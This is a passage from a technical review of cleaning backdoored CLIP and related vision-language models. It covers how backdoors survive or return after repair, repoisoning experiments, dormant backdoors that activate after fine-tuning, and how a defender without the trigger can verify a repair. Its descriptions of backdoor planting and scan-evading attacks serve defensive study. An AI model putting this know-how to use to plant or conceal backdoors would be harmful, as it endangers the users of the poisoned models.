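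PAR also moves a model away from its backdoored state, but it measures distance by the embeddings of clean images. Two models can have very different embeddings and still have similar weights, so the large change in embeddings under PAR does not show that the repaired models would pass this test.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) finds the same pattern in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights that modify a larger model. After cleaning, one adapter had an attack success rate of 0%. Training on five poisoned examples for one epoch raised it to 100%, while the base model and an adapter trained without a backdoor stayed at 0%. In a second test, the cleaned adapter again reached 100%, but the base model also reached 25%. Five examples were therefore enough for some new learning, which would have looked like part of the old backdoor returning if the base model had not been included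 as a control.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports the experiment closest to CLIP, on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. After two existing defences that remove parts of the network, 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose more slowly after OrthoPurify, the method the paper introduces. The experiment didn't include a model that was clean from the start, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the new poisoning rather than the original backdoor.

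No one appears to have run this kind of experiment on a cleaned CLIP model. Verma and colleagues ran a related test in which the trusted data included a few poisoned pairs. Because those pairs were present during cleaning, the result could reflect incomplete removal, relearning or both.

### Longer cleaning and ordinary training afterwards

Cleaning for longer can remove more of a backdoor but lower accuracy further, as in Singh and colleagues' ten-epoch CleanCLIP run. But in Verma and colleagues' models with self-supervised pretraining, attack success sometimes rose again during CleanCLIP, even though all the data was clean. This is the most direct evidence that a backdoor in CLIP can return without new poison. A defender who stops at a good checkpoint therefore cannot assume that further training on clean data is safe.

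Evidence on a second round of cleaning is limited to a few methods. A second round of InverTune removed backdoors that the first had only weakened, and TSC repeats its two stages as part of its normal procedure. Nobody seems to have tried a second round of CleanCLIP or PAR on a backdoor that survived the first. The result is hard to predict for PAR because the second round would push the embeddings away from the partly cleaned model, and the loss would not prevent them from moving back towards the original backdoored model.

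After cleaning, many users train a new classifier on the image encoder without changing the encoder's weights. Liang and colleagues did this with 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | No cleaning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 64.6 / 0.2 | 63.2 / 0.2 |
| Blended | 64.4 / 0.1 | 63.1 / 0.1 |
| TrojVQA | 64.6 / 0.0 | 63.5 / 0.1 |
| BadCLIP | 64.4 / 99.1 | 63.2 / 66.4 |

After cleaning with CleanCLIP, BadCLIP still fooled the new classifier two-thirds of the time. The other attacks failed even without cleaning. This is probably because their triggers, unlike BadCLIP's, only move images towards the target's captions, and the new classifier doesn't use captions.

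The low rates for BadNet may not hold for a model poisoned from the start of pretraining, since BadNet usually succeeded against the classifier that Bansal and colleagues trained on their poisoned CC3M encoder. The encoder did not change in either experiment, so neither shows a backdoor returning.

Someone who adapts CLIP to medical images or product photographs may instead fine-tune the whole encoder. None of the studies discussed here fine-tuned the encoder of a cleaned CLIP model on clean data for a new task and then tested whether the old trigger still worked. Such training could change the weights further and weaken what remains of the backdoor, or it could strengthen it, as happened during some of Verma and colleagues' runs.

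An attacker could also design a backdoor to appear only after later fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack on pretrained image encoders in which the backdoor stays inactive until the victim adapts the encoder to a new task. This differs from failed cleaning because there may be no working backdoor to find before adaptation. In both cases, the defender can learn little about the adapted model by testing the downloaded or repaired one, and should test again after any later fine-tuning.

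### When someone poisons the cleaned model again

An attacker who knows that a defender uses PAR might try to make it restore an old backdoor. PAR only requires the new embeddings to be far from those of the model it is cleaning. Suppose a defender cleans a backdoored model, an attacker poisons the cleaned model, and the defender runs PAR again. The original backdoored model is a possible solution for the second run, because the first run moved the embeddings far away from it. PAR could in principle remove the new backdoor by bringing back the old one.

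Singh and colleagues tested this with Blended-Stripes on a ResNet-50 model:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 58.6 | 98.6 |
| Cleaned with PAR | 53.5 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned again | 53.7 | 98.0 |
| Cleaned with PAR again | 48.2 | 0.1 |

The original backdoor did not return in the model repaired with PAR, and the second repair was as effective as the first. But each repair lowered accuracy, so an attacker who can keep poisoning the model could ruin it just by forcing repeated repairs.

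The test covers only one trigger, Blended-Stripes, which PAR removes almost perfectly. BadNet-Stripes would be a harder test of PAR, because PAR removes it only partly from this type of model, so a second attack would start from a partly working backdoor.

The 98.0% rate after the second poisoning also doesn't show that the first repair failed. If Singh and colleagues used their usual amount of poisoned data, a fully repaired model would have reached a similar rate, as clean models do. Researchers could test whether PAR leaves part of the backdoor in place by poisoning a repaired model and a clean one with the same, much smaller amount of data and comparing how quickly each learns the backdoor.

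## Checking a cleaned model when the trigger is unknown

The most important metric in published comparisons of cleaning methods is attack success, which researchers can measure because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender who downloaded a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure attack success.

Researchers also use the trigger to choose among fine-tuned checkpoints. For one of their backdoored OpenAI models, Verma and colleagues ran 85 learning rates (including some repeats) for 20 epochs each, producing 1,700 checkpoints. A defender without the trigger could not tell which of these were clean. Choosing the most accurate could easily be a mistake, because a checkpoint that has barely changed keeps both its accuracy and its backdoor. Results selected using the trigger show what a method can achieve with ideal settings, and a defender should expect to do somewhat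 worse.

### When to stop

A simple rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance and keep the last checkpoint. Verma and colleagues examined this rule on their two BadNet models with ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on 6 million pairs. They plotted accuracy against attack success after each epoch of CleanCLIP.

The rule worked for the model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone. Three runs with different learning rates all moved smoothly towards high accuracy and low attack success. Verma and colleagues conclude that a defender can fine-tune such a model for as long as resources allow and keep the final model.

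It failed for the model whose pretraining had also included self-supervised losses. In all three runs, the best checkpoint came partway through, before the model got worse again, and a defender could not have identified it without knowing the trigger.

The advice needs some caution even for the contrastive-only model, because higher learning rates left less of the backdoor, and a run with too low a rate could settle just as smoothly with the backdoor intact. The learning rate also decayed towards zero on a cosine schedule, which makes any run settle near the end. The published curves don't cover the vision transformer or the OpenAI models, which lost accuracy during cleaning even with contrastive-only pretraining.

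Larger updates may cause some of the two-loss model's instability. Its search included learning rates up to 3e-3, a hundred times the highest rate tried for the contrastive-only model.

### The checks in order

No published study tests a complete procedure for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. Researchers have tested some steps of the procedure below, and the others are inferences from their results.

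| Check | What a pass shows | What it cannot show | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record accuracy before cleaning | Nothing yet, but it gives the baseline for measuring damage | Whether the model has a backdoor | Standard practice |
| 2. Plant a known backdoor in a copy and clean the copy | The recipe removes this trigger from this model | That it removes the unknown trigger | Researchers have tested the parts; using them as a check is an inference |
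| 3. Repeat with other kinds of trigger | The recipe works on more than one kind | That it works on every kind | Tests show that results vary by trigger; the choice of triggers is an inference |
| 4. Run trigger inversion before and after cleaning | The search finds no easy route to any label on the list | That no weak backdoor or unlisted target remains | Tested on uncleaned models; using it to verify a repair is mostly an inference |
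| 5. Measure accuracy on data unlike the trusted set, and retrieval | The model kept those abilities | Whether the backdoor is gone | Tested |

The first and last checks should use the same datasets and captions, since cleaning can reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. The defender should keep the original model file, because they may have to start again with a different method if a check fails.

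### Planting a known backdoor

Bansal and colleagues carried out the main parts of this check when they planted a BadNet backdoor in OpenAI's ResNet-50 model and cleaned it. They also tried the trigger on the original model, where its success rate was 0%. A defender can use the same steps to test a recipe on a suspect model:

1. Choose a trigger and a target label, and measure how often the trigger already produces that label in the suspect model.
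2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on poisoned pairs until the trigger almost always works. Keep these pairs out of the trusted data.
3. Clean the copy with the exact recipe planned for the real model, including the trusted data, the learning rate and the stopping rule.
4. Measure the trigger's success rate again and compare it with the rate from step 1.
5. If the result is good enough, apply the recipe to the suspect model and discard the copy.

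Planting takes little computation, so a defender can afford a separate copy for each trigger, which prevents the planted backdoors from affecting one another.

Testing a cleaning recipe on a single planted trigger is not enough. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, cleaning with MSCOCO removed the Blended backdoor but not BadNet, so a defender who had planted only Blended would have approved that recipe.

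A reasonable minimum set of triggers to test is a patch of random noise, a striped patch, a faint overlay of shapes or text, a warp, and an optimised patch like BadCLIP's. The defender should also vary the target label, which made a large difference to BadNet-Stripes.

The defender can also use the planted triggers to choose the settings and the stopping point. If attack success in the copies falls and stays low through the last epochs, it is reasonable to keep the last checkpoint of the real model. If it falls and then rises, the defender should change the recipe instead of trying to stop the real model at the epoch where attack success in the copies was lowest. The defender should leave at least one kind of trigger out of this tuning, so that the final test includes a kind that did not influence these choices.

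A failure is more informative than a pass. If a striped patch still works half the time after cleaning, the recipe is too weak for at least one trigger that an attacker could easily make. Even if the recipe removes all five planted backdoors, the unknown trigger could be of a sixth kind. The planted backdoors also come from brief fine-tuning, while the real one may date from pretraining, and nobody has shown how well removing one kind predicts removing the other.

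### Searching for a trigger before and after

Trigger inversion is the only check here that looks for the unknown backdoor directly. Jindal et al., who developed CLIP-Inspector, ran the best test of it as a yes-or-no check for backdoors in CLIP.

For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector records how often the recovered pattern works and the average loss during the search. It converts both into $z$-scores, the number of standard deviations from the mean of all the candidates, and subtracts one from the other:

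$$
S(c)=z_{\text{success}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)
$$

A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low loss, so its score should be high. The method standardises the scores again and flags the model if the highest standardised score is at least 2.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 prompt-tuned models, ten clean and forty backdoored. It classified 47 correctly, with one false alarm and two missed backdoors. It scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for Neural Cleanse, which is chance level. Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since one false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

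The threshold of 2 may not suit other models. If the scores of 50 harmless classes were independent and followed a bell curve, at least one would exceed 2 about 68% of the time. The clean models in the test evidently did not behave like that, but a different model or a longer list of labels might. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few models known to be clean or poisoned. The planted copies can serve as the poisoned ones, but a defender still needs a trustworthy clean model of the same type.

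All three errors involved datasets on which the models were weak: aircraft types, textures and satellite images. Average accuracy on classes left out of the prompt tuning was between 31% and 46% for these datasets, the lowest of the ten. Jindal and colleagues argue that nobody would bother to backdoor such a weak model. But a user may rely on a generally strong model for a specialised task on which it is weak, and a scan of that task's labels could be unreliable.

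After cleaning, the defender should add the pattern found in the earlier scan to fresh images and check whether it still works. The defender should also repeat the whole search, because the model may have learned to resist only that pattern. If the new search finds a pattern that works, running the same search on a clean model shows how much success to expect without a backdoor.

There is little evidence about how sensitive these scans are after a repair. The 50 models had not been cleaned, and most of their backdoors were strong. The most relevant result is that CLIP-Inspector reliably detected an attack that was built to evade the search and worked only 64% of the time on average. Jindal and colleagues report no test on a backdoor that works 5% or 10% of the time, which is what an incomplete repair often leaves. They measured their own repairs with the real triggers, not with a second scan.

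Scanning with too few images could make a backdoored model look clean. The recovered patterns worked 5% to 10% less often with 500 images than with the usual 1,000, and 50% to 60% less often with 100. The method is also untested on semantic triggers, where an ordinary object or scene, rather than an added pattern, activates the backdoor.

### Testing the model as people will use it

Many developers use only CLIP's image encoder and train their own classifier on its embeddings. For the BadNet model of Bansal and colleagues, the table compares zero-shot classification with their linear probe (attack success rate, in percent):

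| Use of the image encoder | Poisoned | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | 99.9 | 10.5 |
| Linear probe trained on clean data | 89.8 | 3.7 |

Clean training data did not protect the classifier from a backdoor in the encoder. Its accuracy was about the same with either encoder, so a developer who checked only accuracy could not have told them apart. Bansal and colleagues report similar results for other attacks but give no figures.

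A zero-shot test does not reliably predict the results for other uses, as PAR's retrieval results with Blended-Triangles showed. The defender should therefore test the planted triggers in the finished application, using the trained classifier, the search index, or the prompts that users will type.

The backdoor's target may not be one of the application's classes. For example, a classifier for medical scans has no "banana" label, but a backdoor that targets "banana" could still push every triggered scan into the same diagnosis. The defender can then compare predictions with and without the trigger and look for a class whose share grows sharply.

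Distances between embeddings cannot replace this test. With the Blended trigger, Bansal and colleagues found that the mean squared distance between the embeddings of triggered images and their originals was 0.71 after fine-tuning on labelled images and 0.57 after CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP did better by this measure, but only the classifier fine-tuned on labelled images had an attack success rate of 0%.

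### How many triggered images to test

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of no successes in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$
p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

| Triggered images, none successful | Highest compatible rate |
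|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% |

A trigger that fails on all 500 images tested could still work about 0.6% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 images would have a 45% chance of at least one success. A clean model also puts about 0.1% of images in the target class by mistake, so distinguishing a small remaining backdoor from these errors takes thousands of images. The full ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images and takes little compute to run.

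Testing on more images reduces only the sampling error. With 50,000 images, that error at a rate of 42% would be only about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the 6.1-point standard deviation between Singh and colleagues' runs of PAR against BadNet-Stripes. If the test is already large, the defender therefore learns more from repeating the repair with a different random seed than from adding images. The formula also applies only to the tested trigger and doesn't limit the success rate of an unknown one.

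### What a cleaning report should state

Missing details can make a repair hard to judge or repeat. Bansal and colleagues, for example, give the length of their MSCOCO and SBU Captions repairs as ten epochs in the text and five in the table. Verma and colleagues mention up to 14 learning rates in the main text, while their appendix lists as many as 85 for a single model. Someone who publishes or hands over a cleaned model should include:

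- **The starting model:** where the file came from, its checksum, and the losses used in pretraining, if known.
- **The trusted data:** its source, its size, and how the defender checked it.
- **The recipe:** the method and all its settings, including augmentations, the number of epochs and the random seed.
- **The choice of checkpoint:** the stopping rule, the number of runs and checkpoints considered, and whether any attack result influenced the choice.
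- **Accuracy:** results before and after cleaning for each dataset and for retrieval, not just an average.
- **Planted triggers:** how the defender made and planted each one, its target, and its success rate before planting, after planting and after cleaning. The report should give counts as well as percentages, and say which triggers the defender used for tuning.
- **Trigger inversion:** the list of candidate labels, the size and shape of the patterns allowed, the number of images, and the results on a clean model.
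- **Uses tested:** zero-shot classification, retrieval, a trained classifier or the whole application.
- **Failures:** every trigger that still worked and every check the defender skipped.

None of these tests can establish that a model is free of backdoors, so the conclusion should claim only what they support. For example, it could make a claim that others can check, such as "The recipe reduced the success rates of five planted triggers to below 1% in zero-shot classification, and a scan of 1,000 labels found no target."
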